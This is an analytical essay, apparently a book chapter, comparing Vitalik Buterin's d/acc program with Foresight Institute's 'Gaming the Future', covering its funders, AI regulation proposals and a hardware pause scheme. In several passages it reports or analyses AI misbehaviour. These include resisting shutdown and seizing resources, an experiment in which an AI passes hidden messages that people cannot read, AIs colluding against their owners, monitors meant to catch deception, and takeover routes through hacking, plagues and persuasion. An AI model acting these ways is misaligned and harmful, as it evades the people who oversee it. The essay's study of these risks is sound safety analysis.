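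The Future of Life Institute's spending grew from $17 million in 2024 to $46 million in 2025. According to the institute's *Finances*, Buterin is its largest donor "by far" but has no role in its decisions because he gave the money without conditions.

On March 13, 2026, Buterin publicly criticized how the institute was using it. He said the institute had turned from its original plan toward cultural and political campaigns. By his account, the institute did so because AGI was approaching quickly and somebody had to counter large AI companies' lobbying. He had raised his concerns privately several times.

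His main example was biological safety. The institute wanted machines that make biological material, and AI models, to refuse dangerous requests. Buterin called this "very fragile", because people can trick a model into answering or retrain it. He feared that when such restrictions failed, their supporters would next try to ban open-source AI, and finally help one trusted company dominate the world. He also expected governments to exempt their own security agencies, which he considered a source of the danger.

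The institute could accept the first of these criticisms without accepting the rest. Imperfect locks can be worth having, as Nielsen argued about bans, and installing one on a DNA-printing machine doesn't require supporting a ban on open-source AI. The proposal is also close to the monitor that Foresight's authors suggested in 2017, though Buterin was more doubtful about the idea than they were. He did praise some of the institute's recent work, including research on preventing concentrated power and a declaration on "pro-human AI" that brought together conservatives, progressives and libertarians.

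The accounts partly support his description. Spending on media and outreach roughly tripled, from about $1.9 million in 2024 to $5.8 million in 2025, but its share of the budget rose only from 11 to 13 percent. Grants to other organizations rose from 49 to 58 percent of the budget. The figures are inconclusive because grants can fund campaigns as well as laboratories.

### Tallinn's pledge and the FTX Future Fund

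In 2020, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a director of the Future of Life Institute since its founding, pledged to give away each year through 2024 at least 20,000 times that year's lowest ether price. By his own account, the lowest price in 2023 was about $1,190, so he owed $23.8 million, and he gave about $44 million. Much of this went to AI safety, partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks several advisors to recommend grants.

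Tallinn has more say over the Future of Life Institute than Buterin does. An earlier version of the institute's *Finances* named Tallinn as the only exception to its rule that donors do not influence its positions. Foresight's 2017 paper quoted his calculation about sharing out the galaxy, and Buterin thanked him for comments on the 2023 essay. Like Benet, Tallinn had some connection to both groups, but this doesn't show that he carried ideas from one to the other.

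Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became a large donor much faster. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with the goal of giving away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By the end of June it reported about $132 million in grants and investments. Its AI funding included $5 million for Ought to build a research assistant that uses language models. FTX's bankruptcy managers later counted $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety. Bankman-Fried's companies also bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic.

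In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which did not have enough to repay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10 and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) called the collapse the biggest AI story of the week because Bankman-Fried had been a major donor to AI safety. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

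Researchers who had already received their grants also risked losing the money. The managers of a bankrupt company can sometimes sue to recover money it gave away and use it to repay creditors. The technology writer Molly White reported that FTX's managers filed a series of suits in November 2024, some against nonprofits that had received FTX money.

Buterin's gift was just as sudden but much safer for its recipients, who had already sold the tokens and so could not lose the money in a later Shiba Inu crash. The Future Fund's grantees depended on their donor's company staying in business until they were paid. Tallinn's pledge carried an intermediate risk, since its value rose and fell with the price of ether, but a fall did not cancel it.

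The FTX collapse also weakens the hope, shared by Foresight and Ethereum, that cryptocurrency lets people cooperate without a trusted middleman. FTX was itself a middleman, and its customers trusted Bankman-Fried to keep their money much as they would have trusted a bank, with less supervision. A defender of smart contracts could reasonably argue that the collapse is a reason to use them. But most of FTX's customers could have kept their own keys and chose the company for its convenience.

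### Zuzalu

From late March to late May 2023, Buterin and other organizers gathered about 200 people to live together in Zuzalu, a temporary town on the coast of Montenegro. Many residents came from the Ethereum community, and others worked on cryptography, life extension or new kinds of community. Visitors came for shorter events on particular subjects.

One of these events was an unconference (a meeting whose participants choose the sessions) on existential risk and cryptocurrency. It was announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, so the organizers were looking for both people interested in AI risk and Ethereum developers.

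Residents also compared their estimates of when advanced AI would arrive, and Buterin reproduced the resulting chart in *d/acc* to show how widely people disagreed. He used it to introduce the criticism he found most convincing, that there is time to build filters, vaccines and secure software if powerful AI is 50 years away, but these defenses may arrive too late if it is three years away. This is Bostrom's window between weapon and shield, with AI as the weapon.

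Buterin's caption does not name the people whose estimates appear on the chart, so it does not show whether anyone from Foresight was there. Their presence would prove little, because Buterin could have read Foresight's book online since the previous year. Zuzalu is better evidence that he was hearing arguments about AI risk in person six months before he wrote about d/acc.

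## November 2023: Buterin's essay and the sources it names

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* on November 27, 2023, during two public disputes about technology. On October 16, Marc Andreessen had published a 5,200-word manifesto, repeating "We believe" 113 times by Fortune's count (2023). He called AI a "philosopher's stone" that could cure illnesses and stop pandemics, and he named sustainability and technology ethics among the enemies of techno-optimism. In mid-November, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and he returned within days.

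Commentators disagreed about what Buterin was responding to. A December column in Fortune (2023) presented his 10,000-word essay as a reply to Andreessen, while Unchained presented it as a response to the split at OpenAI between effective altruists and effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin mentions both disputes in his opening, but his main question, whether people should welcome new technology whatever it does, comes from Andreessen. He uses OpenAI as an example of a fault he finds in many plans to save the world. Its board was supposed to restrain a profit-seeking company, but a few people made a major decision based on secret information and refused to explain it.

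### Why technology is good and AI is different

Buterin begins with a chart of life expectancy over the past century. Both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but the overall rise is far larger than any of them. He concludes that delay also causes deaths. He complains that medical ethicists treat 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic.

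Climate change is the main exception he allows, and he expects people to deal with it as they dealt with London's smog and the hole in the ozone layer. He argues that newer technology often fixes the problems older technology caused, but only if people set out to fix them. Governments protected the ozone layer by signing the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after decades of research that governments and companies funded out of concern for the climate. The need for deliberate effort is his chief disagreement with Andreessen, who trusted a "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation to bring progress by itself.

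People lived through the smog before they cleaned it up. The rule fails if a technology kills everyone before its successor arrives, and Buterin thinks AI could do that. He compares its arrival to humans overtaking monkeys, and thinks comparing it to the printing press or the airplane is misleading. He argues that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to take the Earth's resources and to protect itself from people who might try to switch it off. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average. He admits that the argument is speculative, but says it has survived more than ten years of criticism.

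Human survival alone would not satisfy Buterin. When he asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, they most often chose Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which AIs called Minds run a comfortable civilization. Buterin objects that the humans in it are pets. He also doubts that people could stay in charge of much cleverer machines. He compares this to being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, whom you could probably talk into signing a paper that set you free.

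His remaining fear is about how governments could use AI. Even the harshest empires had remote corners where people could regroup, because rulers could not watch everywhere. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin worries that similar tools would let a political elite of 500 control a country. Robot armies would also replace soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire. He imagines a dictator who gets drunk, reads insults on Twitter and sends an invasion force across the border, all within two hours.

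### Mountains, islands and steppes

Buterin's alternative to central control depends on the historical claim that free, decentralized government lasts longer where attack is difficult. Mountains have helped Switzerland, which gives its cantons wide powers and settles major questions by referendum, survive among stronger neighbors. According to the political scientist James C. Scott, mountains also helped the people of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, stay outside the surrounding states. Buterin's discussion of islands relies on the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts sea powers with land powers. He gives the Eurasian steppe, where little stood in an invader's way, as the opposite example. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he urged people to make the world look more like mountains and rivers.

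A few selected examples cannot prove the rule. Afghanistan and North Korea are also mountainous, and neither is known for its freedom. Scott also argues that many of Zomia's people moved to the hills to escape states, so they already wanted freedom before the mountains may have helped them keep it.

It also matters who controls the defense. A medieval castle made defense much easier than attack, and it protected the lord from both his king and his peasants. A missile shield likewise protects whoever its commander chooses, unlike a mask, which protects its wearer. Buterin partly allows for this by letting the "d" in d/acc stand for decentralization and democracy as well as defense.

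His second argument for defense comes from Gitcoin, the funding platform he had advised. Gitcoin uses quadratic funding, a formula under which a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the gifts it receives. If 100 people give $1 each, the total is (100 × √1)², or $10,000, but if one person gives $100, the total is only $100. A matching fund supplies the difference between the gifts and the total, and organizers scale the payments down to fit what the fund holds.

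In Gitcoin's fourth round, some of the biggest winners were Twitter influencers who other donors thought did more harm than good. The formula let people show support but not opposition, and Buterin says a completely neutral version would fund both sides of a war. For the fifth round he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, an idea many people hated. In the simplest version, if 20 people each spent $1 against the project with 100 supporters, its total would fall to (100 − 20)², or $6,400.

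Buterin took this as a sign that groups find it much harder to agree on punishments than on rewards, which is why even democratic organizations often leave punishment to a small board. Defensive technology leaves them with fewer punishments to agree on. If vaccines arrive quickly, there is less pressure to go after people who spread a disease. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch each hacker. This argument doesn't depend on Swiss history and is probably the stronger of the two.

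### Four fields of defense

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He splits the physical part by size and the digital part by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is.

| Field | Danger | One of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical defense | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected |
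| Biological defense | Natural and engineered epidemics | Open-source vaccines that people take as a nose spray |
| Cyber defense | Attacks that almost everyone recognizes, such as theft from a wallet | Proof of citizenship that hides the citizen's name |
| Information defense | Falsehoods and scams, where people may dispute who is at fault | Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on Twitter |

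**Large-scale physical defense.** Buterin thinks tools for surviving without long supply chains are more neglected than missile defenses, because he expects the collapse of those chains to cause most deaths in a nuclear war. His example, Starlink, meets only part of his own test, because one company, SpaceX, runs it and can refuse to connect a customer. Local stores of food or solar panels would do better, since no distant company could cut off access to them. He also counts self-sufficient settlements on other planets as defense, because some people would survive a disaster on Earth.

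Biological defense was the most developed field, since Balvi had been funding such work for a year and a half. Buterin hoped that people around the world could get a vaccine, made nearby from a published design, within a month of an outbreak.

**Cyber defense.** The proof of citizenship uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a website wants each citizen of a country to vote once:

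1. The government has already put a digital signature on the data in each passport.
2. The voter's phone checks the signature privately. It also computes a code that is always the same for that passport on that website.
3. The phone sends the site the code and a proof that a validly signed passport lies behind it, but not the passport's data.
4. The site accepts the vote unless it has seen the code before.

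Residents of Zuzalu had already used a related tool, Zupass, to show they lived there without revealing who they were. The method still requires trusting whoever issues the documents. A government that signed 1,000 false passports could cast 1,000 votes, and the site could not detect the fraud.

**Information defense.** Community Notes ranks corrections by whether they have support across political divides, not just by their total support. Suppose 100 people on the left and 100 on the right rate two notes. Ninety on the left and 5 on the right like the first note, while 45 on each side like the second. The first has more supporters, 95 to 90, but Community Notes would rank the second higher. This makes it harder for one side to use notes against the other, but a true note may never appear if one side dislikes it.

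Buterin placed scams between cyber and information defense because people argue about them less than about politics but more than about theft. MetaMask already blocked known scam sites, and he wanted every wallet to explain what its users were about to sign. Fifteen months later, Bybit lost $1.5 billion because its staff signed a transaction without a trustworthy explanation of what it would do.

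He concedes that some of his examples are not really about defense. They help well-meaning people agree, so he suggests calling them "democracy acceleration". One is Carbonvote, which let holders of ether signal whether they wanted to reverse the theft from The DAO. Buterin considered it useful but flawed, because votes counted in proportion to wealth and a few large holders dominated the result. Foresight's authors had objected in 2017 to any such reversal, while Buterin wanted a fairer way to decide on one.

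### Polls on delay and monopoly

Buterin admits that the four fields do little against a hostile superintelligence. He considers the usual safety plan, in which one international body builds or controls the most advanced AI, and argues that people do not trust anyone with that power. As evidence, he cites nine online polls he ran that month, in which he asked whether people would rather see a dangerous AI monopolized by one group with a ten-year head start or delayed for everyone by ten years. The group was a corporation, a government or a multinational body, and he asked about each on three platforms. Respondents preferred delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven.

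Buterin acknowledges that each poll was small and relies on the fact that all nine agreed. If people had no preference, the polls would all favor delay only 1 time in 512 (0.5⁹). That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because one person could answer about all three monopolists, so the nine results are not independent. Even if the agreement wasn't luck, the sample could be biased, since people who follow the co-founder of Ethereum are unusually likely to dislike monopolies.

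Invented numbers can illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose 80 percent of committed decentralizers and 35 percent of everyone else prefer delay. If 80 percent of respondents are committed decentralizers, delay gets 71 percent of their votes (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.35), more than two to one. If only 30 percent of the public are committed decentralizers, delay gets about 49 percent of the public's votes and loses.

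Voters also could not choose several licensed companies, a shorter delay or no restriction at all. A preference for delay does not show that anyone could enforce one, and in 2002 Bostrom doubted that anyone could.

Early in the essay, the polls worry Buterin because he thinks people may have become so suspicious of technology that they forget how many people can die because of a ten-year delay. Later he treats the same polls as a warning to regulators, and wonders whether an outright ban on the most extreme AI research might be more popular than licenses that favor a few companies. He can hold both opinions, but if the public really undervalues technology, its preference for delay is a weaker guide to policy.

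### Merging with AI

Buterin also doubted that many competing AIs would keep one another in check for long. He suggested that people should become part of the superintelligence, starting with ordinary tools such as drawing programs in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture. Most image generators instead make the picture from a single instruction. Brain-computer interfaces would come next and could shorten an exchange between a person and a machine from seconds to milliseconds. The last stage would be uploading, or running a human mind on a computer, after which backups could protect a person's life.

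Buterin knows this sounds strange and has dangers of its own, since such devices could read and alter thoughts. He therefore wants a security-conscious open-source movement to lead the work rather than private companies. He also sees a practical advantage in telling developers to build, but to choose carefully what they build. The AI safety movement had mostly told them to stop, while accelerationists had told them they were already heroes.

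One of Buterin's own arguments counts against the plan. He dismisses the world of *Star Trek*, where people command intelligent computers, because civilizations that let the machines decide would outcompete it. The same competition would favor an AI with no human part over one that had to wait for a human brain. Uploading might remove the delay, but nobody knows how to upload a mind, and AI developers are not waiting for a method. He would presumably reply that every other path he considered leaves people as pets, so even an unlikely one deserves work.

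### The writers Buterin cited

Buterin does not name Foresight, its book or any of the book's authors in the essay. He credits the central idea to effective altruist writing on differential technology development, whose debt to Drexler had dropped out of the Oxford paper he recommended. But several people he cites had spoken to Foresight's Intelligent Cooperation group. King (2021), in *Intelligent Cooperation*, a report on that year's seminars, lists 44 speakers, among them three people whom Buterin mentions and one author of the Oxford paper:

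| Speaker | What Buterin cites | Subject at Foresight in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| David Friedman | A forecast about privacy, from his book *Future Imperfect* | Property rights in space |
| Glen Weyl | "Pluralist" politics, which d/acc could include | Quadratic funding, and property whose owners must sell at the price they name |
| Robin Hanson | A reply to Andreessen's manifesto | Futarchy, prediction markets and aliens |
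| Anders Sandberg | The Oxford paper, which he co-wrote | Cooperation with distant civilizations |

The subjects match only for Weyl, whose talk on April 14, 2021, explained the formula that Gitcoin uses. Buterin did not need the talk, because he had co-authored the formula. He had also corresponded with Hanson since 2014.

Friedman predicted a compromise in which cameras watch people in the street while cryptography keeps their online lives private. Buterin calls this one of his big hopes but fears that it is failing, because websites increasingly make visitors log in and block tools that hide their location. Buterin had probably also heard Friedman in the video of Foresight's 2010 futarchy debate, but the prediction he borrows in 2023 comes from a book Friedman published in 2008.

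An overlap of this size is not surprising, because Foresight invited 44 people, many of them economists and cryptographers who write about markets, privacy and decentralization, and Buterin reads widely on the same subjects. Other writers he relies on more heavily, including Scott and Paine, are not on King's list.

Foresight was using the term "differential technology development" before Buterin did. In December 2021, the year before the Oxford researchers released their paper, Duettmann wrote in her introduction to King's report that the institute wanted to support "differential technology development" in areas that make great futures more likely. She probably took the phrase from the same literature as Buterin, since effective altruists were already using it.

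Some of Buterin's arguments are closer to Foresight's than his citations suggest. He observes that anyone who could hack people's wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and that most of it has stayed safe for over a decade. Miller had told Foresight's group that the "Darwinism of the cryptosphere" would leave only the most secure systems. Both men drew on the same experience, but Miller was predicting which software would survive, while Buterin was saying that security had improved. Buterin had watched thefts from Ethereum's users since 2016, so he did not need to learn about them from Foresight.

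Like Foresight's 2017 paper, Buterin also groups biology with "later nanotech". This is weak evidence of influence, since anybody who sorts physical threats by size would put the two together. His remark that Switzerland and the island states combine easy "voluntary trade" with difficult "involuntary invasion" is weak evidence too. It comes close to Foresight's rule of consent, but libertarians had contrasted trade with force long before Foresight or Buterin did.

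Buterin's list of improvements in computer security includes special chips in phones, browsers that isolate one application from another, and the secure operating systems GrapheneOS and QubesOS, but not object capabilities or seL4, the remedies that Foresight's authors pressed hardest. A writer who had just learned about security from *Gaming the Future* would probably have mentioned at least one of them.

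In the passage on merging, Buterin recommends the Open Agency Architecture, which would split an AI into separate parts for interpreting the world, making plans and carrying them out, with people giving feedback in between. The idea may come indirectly from Drexler. It resembles his Comprehensive AI Services, and he used the phrase "open agency" for a later version of that proposal. But Buterin does not mention him, and the similar work is Drexler's AI research at Oxford, not anything Foresight published.

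### The reviewers

Buterin thanks eight people by name for feedback, along with Balvi's volunteers. The eight came from different sides of the argument. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen's investment firm. Nate Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warned that AI could kill everyone. Eli Dourado was an economist who wrote about speeding up progress, and Karl Floersch had co-founded Optimism, a company that makes Ethereum cheaper to use. The others were Juan Benet, Jaan Tallinn, the entrepreneur Vincent Weisser and the investor Morgan Beller. Beller, a friend of Buterin's, told him in an interview for her firm, NFX, that they had walked three continents together.

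Neither Buterin nor any of the eight spoke in the 2021 seminars. Benet and Tallinn had other well-documented connections to Foresight, and Benet's were closer. Besides endorsing the book, he gave a talk at Foresight's workshop on cryptography, security and AI on October 4 and 5, almost certainly in 2022. Foresight Institute Radio's *Crypto Tools for Paretotopia* is a recording of that talk. Foresight Institute's *Crypto Tools for Pareto(r)opia* may be the same talk, though Foresight presents him there as a guest of its book club on the third chapter. At least one reviewer had therefore publicly discussed the book's main idea, using the book's name for it, before he read Buterin's draft.

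Tallinn was connected more to the institute than to the book. In late 2021 Foresight Institute announced him as a confirmed speaker at its annual Vision Weekend conference, held that December in San Francisco and at a French castle. The same list included Martin Lundfall of the Ethereum Foundation. In an Effective Altruism Forum notice for the 2023 conference, Esther named Tallinn among the well-known people Foresight had worked with.

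Either Benet or Tallinn could have told Buterin about Foresight's ideas, but nobody has published their suggestions. Reviewers often correct a fact or question an argument without supplying new ideas. If Benet did recommend the book, Buterin did not use its most recognizable words, "Paretotopia" and "Paretotropian", in the essay. Both men also had reasons to be on the list that were unrelated to Foresight. Benet ran one of the largest blockchain companies, and Tallinn had been donating cryptocurrency to AI safety for years.

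Two days after the essay appeared, Michael Nielsen (2023) described it in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* as a synthesis of "many ideas often thought to be in tension". Such a synthesis can include ideas picked up in conversation and left uncredited, so the missing citations do not prove that Foresight had no influence. Buterin could settle the matter, but he has made no known public statement about *Gaming the Future*. The explicit connection between the two texts came from Duettmann, who linked to Buterin's essay when she introduced the updated book in October 2024.

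## 2023–2026: Disagreements over competing AIs, state power and pauses

The book and d/acc share many themes, as Duettmann observed, but the two sides agree much less about AI that is far more capable than people. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller want many such AIs to keep one another in check, while Buterin expects that balance to collapse. Both sides distrust central power, but in January 2025 Buterin suggested a way for three international bodies to shut down most of the world's AI hardware.

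### Whether many AIs can stay in balance

In Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the book's chapter on AI, the authors do not try to design an AI with good goals. An AI that wants more resources is dangerous if it can seize them, but if it can get them only by trading, the same desire makes it useful to others. Their argument has four steps:

1. Secure software and physical defenses stop any AI from simply taking what belongs to somebody else.
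2. Each AI is small compared with all the others together, so an AI that attacks one of them has to face the rest.
3. Each AI achieves more by using the others' specialized skills than it could alone, which gives it a reason to uphold the rules.
4. People trade under the same rules and gain too.

The authors admit that the second step can fail. If one AI grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger than it is, it has little to fear from the others, and the general expectation of consent may break down.

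The fourth step has to hold even if AIs are better than people at everything. The argument relies on comparative advantage, a standard result in economics. Suppose that in a day an AI can write 100 reports or mend 10 roofs, while a person can write 2 reports or mend 1 roof. To mend a roof, the AI gives up 10 reports and the person gives up only 2, so both gain if the AI trades 5 reports for each roof the person mends. This proves that some trade is worthwhile, but not that a person can live on it. If another copy of the AI costs $2 a day to run, it can mend roofs for 20 cents each, and the person, who mends one a day, will have to work for 20 cents a day. The authors expect AIs to cooperate with people "if our complexity contributes at all to those goals", but that condition is far from certain.

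Buterin's 2023 objection comes from his experience with Ethereum. The computers that maintain its blockchain can run any of several programs, and the community tries to keep each program below half of the network. The share of one program, Prysm, fell from more than 70 percent to below 45 percent. Buterin noted that this took deliberate effort, and that many markets without such effort have become monopolies. He expected the effort to fail with AI, because an AI that improves itself may pull ahead quickly, and once AIs are more powerful than people, nobody can restore the balance.

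Whether a small lead becomes a large one depends on how self-improvement works. Suppose AI A starts out 10 percent more capable than AI B. If both double every month, A stays 10 percent ahead. But suppose an AI with twice the ability improves four times as fast, so that ability *x* grows by 0.1*x*² per month. After *t* months an AI that started at *x*₀ has reached *x*₀ / (1 − 0.1*x*₀*t*):

| Month | A | B | A's ability as a multiple of B's |
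|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

This would look like healthy competition for six months, after which anyone hoping to restrain the leader would have about three months to do it.

The best reply, which draws on Drexler, is that AIs may not improve alone. Progress would come from many specialized services that improve one another's tools, so a gain in one service would soon reach all its customers. A leader would also need chips and electricity from others. But a company that finds a better way to train AI can keep it secret and sell only the results, and its rivals would then fall behind even if they were its customers.

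Gruetzemacher and Avin (2024) offer some evidence from 43 role-playing games about a race to build advanced AI. Several teams often built it at about the same time, a multipolar outcome, but cyberwarfare was widespread. Such games are better evidence of how people expect one another to behave than of how AIs would behave, so they settle little. They do suggest that several powers can keep pace with one another and still be in conflict.

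### AIs that cooperate too well

The opposite danger is that AIs cooperate with one another and exclude people. Peter McCluskey raised it in *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to the book on his blog, Bayesian Investor. The US Constitution, which the book takes as a model, works partly because politicians find it hard to collude. AIs might find it easier, since they might exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting ideas into words, and might inspect one another's code before making a deal. They could then respect consent among themselves while treating people as an unchecked government would.

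McCluskey compared humanity's position to that of cats, which have trained people to feed them and pay for their medical care. But people also agree among themselves that owners should spay their cats, and cats have no influence on that discussion. He also compared humanity to the Amish, who get lower medical fees because they can credibly promise not to sue. But the Amish have given up forming large groups, so they struggle to protect their way of life when doctors reorganize around large bureaucracies.

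He also doubted that anyone could say what counts as voluntary. Some Amish communities object to the orange safety triangles that governments want on their buggies, and whether the rule violates their consent depends on who owns the road. AIs would raise the same problem on a larger scale, because computers give off heat, and enough of them would warm the Earth whether or not people consented.

The later text of the chapter treats collusion as a serious danger. It describes an experiment by Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. When someone asked about investing in the company, the AI replied by mentioning clouds on the horizon. People could not see the meaning, but another AI worked it out and changed its investment advice.

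The difficulty is that the proposed contracts depend on the same abilities. In one example, Alice and Bob each give an AI agent instructions for sharing work. Alice's agent will send her part if Bob sends his by Friday, and Bob's will send his within an hour of receiving hers. If both agents follow these instructions literally, each waits for the other. But the agents' code is open, so Alice's agent could be allowed to go first once it had verified that Bob's must respond. Two strangers could cooperate this way without a court, but two AIs could also make an equally reliable agreement against their owners. People could not join that agreement because they cannot open their own minds for inspection.

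McCluskey looked for remedies to Drexler, who proposed having several competing AIs answer each question and different AIs criticize the answers. The AIs would have no memory of earlier questions and no more information than the task requires. If each of five critics has an independent 50 percent chance of noticing a deception, the chance that at least one notices is 97 percent (1 − 0.5⁵). If all five share the same blind spot, the chance is still 50 percent. McCluskey thought these precautions were affordable but that ordinary developers would skip them unless many people worried about collusion. He gave Drexler's ideas a 50 percent chance of providing enough time to find something more stable.

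Part of the disagreement is about which outcome is worst. The authors want to prevent any single takeover "at all costs", even one that aims to be benevolent. McCluskey rejects this on his blog, Bayesian Investor, writing that he would much rather live under an AI dictator with Vladimir Putin's goals than be dead. Buterin fears both outcomes. Even if the authors were right that a society of superintelligent AIs would be stable, he would not be satisfied, because it could still keep people as pets.

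For this reason he wants AI to remain a tool at first and people to merge with it later. In *d/acc* he added virtual reality and sensors that read muscle signals as steps toward brain implants, and called the whole path "far from original to me". The authors come close to this view. They suggest that strengthening people may be a more robust strategy than weakening AIs, and ask whether future humans will be "human-AI symbiotes".

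The first stage is already hard to maintain. In MetaMask's wallet for AI agents, the owner still controls the budget, but the agent chooses the trades. Buterin predicted that civilizations in general would find it slow to wait for a person, and the crypto industry already has.

### Central enforcement and its dangers

Governments might prevent a takeover or a deadly release by watching everyone who handles dangerous technology. *Gaming the Future* argues that a world government would consist of individuals, any of whom might be malicious, and would give each of them more reach. Great power also attracts the people who most want it, and even if only good people reached the top, others would try to blackmail or replace them. The book adds Hanson's argument that one country can now destroy itself without destroying the others, whereas a world government that destroyed itself could take everyone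 with it. In 2024 Duettmann added that checks on American power were weakening and that checks on Chinese power were nearly absent.

The Foresight Institute chapter on physical defense proposes an alternative, an "active shield" of automatic monitors that watch one another. It names blockchains such as Ethereum, where many corruptible participants check one another's work, as the closest existing analog. But the shield would have to detect molecular weapons in small buildings, so the authors concede that homes might not remain "privacy fortresses". They also say they greatly fear that the shield is "itself a permanent military takeover". They would still try to build it, because they expect civilization to fare badly without one.

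Buterin was just as wary of enforcement in 2024. In his 80,000 Hours interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he said pausing AI would probably need something close to global government, since whoever built a system just short of catastrophe could earn trillions of dollars. Once the means of enforcement existed, people would fight to control them. He said a ban on superintelligence might lead to a ban on genetic enhancement and finally to enforced economic decline. He also thought distrust of authority extended far beyond American libertarians, because people might accept their own government ruling the world, but not a major government picked at random.

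### Buterin's answer to short timelines

Critics in the AI safety community wanted regulation as well as defenses, because the defenses might come too late if AGI was only three years away. Buterin conceded that his 2023 essay had offered little beyond vague appeals not to build risky AI, so in 2025 he considered what regulation he would support if the risk was high and superintelligence was perhaps five years away.

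He was cautious about rules tied to current technology. California's 2024 bill SB-1047 applied to models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million, and developers were shifting computing from training models to running them. He also thought that militaries were the most likely source of a catastrophe and that governments would exempt them from ordinary laws.

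Buterin's first choice was liability, which lets victims sue those responsible for damage. He wanted it to fall mainly on users, because the user decides what the AI does. Users would then demand AIs that follow instructions, which he compared to "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots that people pilot in Japanese cartoons. Since some users have no money, he would also hold companies liable if they build AI or offer it as a service.

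His most distinctive suggestion was to make owners liable for equipment that an AI takes over. If an AI hacked a laboratory and used the laboratory's equipment to make a virus, the victims could sue the laboratory. Hospitals, power companies and laboratories would then have a reason to install the defenses that d/acc engineers build.

Liability works poorly for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $100 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that to prevent an expected $10 billion in damage. Compulsory insurance would help if an insurer could cover $1 trillion. Buterin himself noted that liability does nothing about militaries and others above the law.

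### A weekly signature for every AI chip

If liability was not enough, Buterin would accept a pause. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He reasoned that a year of emergency effort can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. His most developed version would work like this:

1. Manufacturers put a tamper-resistant chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
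2. Each week, three major international bodies each publish a digital signature. At least one of the three has no military ties.
3. The chip checks the signatures and lets its machine run for another week only if all three are valid.
4. If any body refuses to sign, the machines stop.

The signatures would not name a particular machine, so the same three would work for every machine in the world. The chip could also require proof that the bodies had published the signatures on a blockchain, which would stop the bodies from quietly passing them to a favored army. Inspectors would check random samples of hardware.

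This partly answers Buterin's worry from the year before that people would fight over the lever. Whoever captured one of the three bodies could stop everybody's AI but could not stop only a rival's. They could still threaten to stop everybody's AI unless they got their way.

Requiring all three signatures makes a pause easy to start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each body independently has a 2 percent chance of refusing to sign in a false alarm and a 50 percent chance of refusing in a real emergency:

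| Signatures needed to keep running | Shutdown in a false alarm | Shutdown in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.9% | 87.5% |
| Any two | 0.1% | 50% |

Buterin's rule suits someone who thinks missing an emergency is far worse than stopping unnecessarily. A government whose hospitals and banks depended on AI might choose the other rule.

The rule would also take time to work, because machines sold before it would lack the chip. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new machine had the chip, the old machines would still account for more than 10 percent of the total for over three years. Until then, a pause could not reach even the lower end of Buterin's target unless governments found and shut down the old machines. Governments that feared superintelligence within five years would therefore have had to start almost at once.

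Buterin called both liability and the pause stopgaps, because he expected laptops to match today's supercomputers within about five years. The pause would buy time for defenses, and he preferred it to former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's strategy, in which the United States would win a decisive lead and then make China accept limits. Buterin thought this risked combining an arms race with central control, and that any limits should bind everyone equally. Foresight's authors would agree that a race is dangerous, since they think the belief that a rival is close to a takeover could be enough to start a war.

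The book is more hostile to government than Buterin is, yet it contemplates sensors in private homes and robots that enforce the rules. Buterin would give more power to official bodies but would leave people's laptops alone. They differ because they have different weapons in mind. AI needs large data centers, at least for a few years, while molecular weapons might not need large facilities.

### Strong in one field, weak in another

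Buterin connected the pause to his defensive program by asking how an AI would take over. He matched each possible route with a field of d/acc: cyber defense against hacking computers, biological defense against releasing a plague, and information defense against persuading people to trust the AI and distrust one another.

A clever attacker would target the weakest defense. Suppose the defenses stop 95 percent of attempts by hacking, 95 percent by plague and 50 percent by persuasion. The AI would use persuasion and succeed half the time. Better vaccines would not reduce this risk, but raising the defense against persuasion to 75 percent would halve it. Clean air is still worth having because it protects against natural epidemics, but money spent where progress is easiest may do little against a superintelligence.

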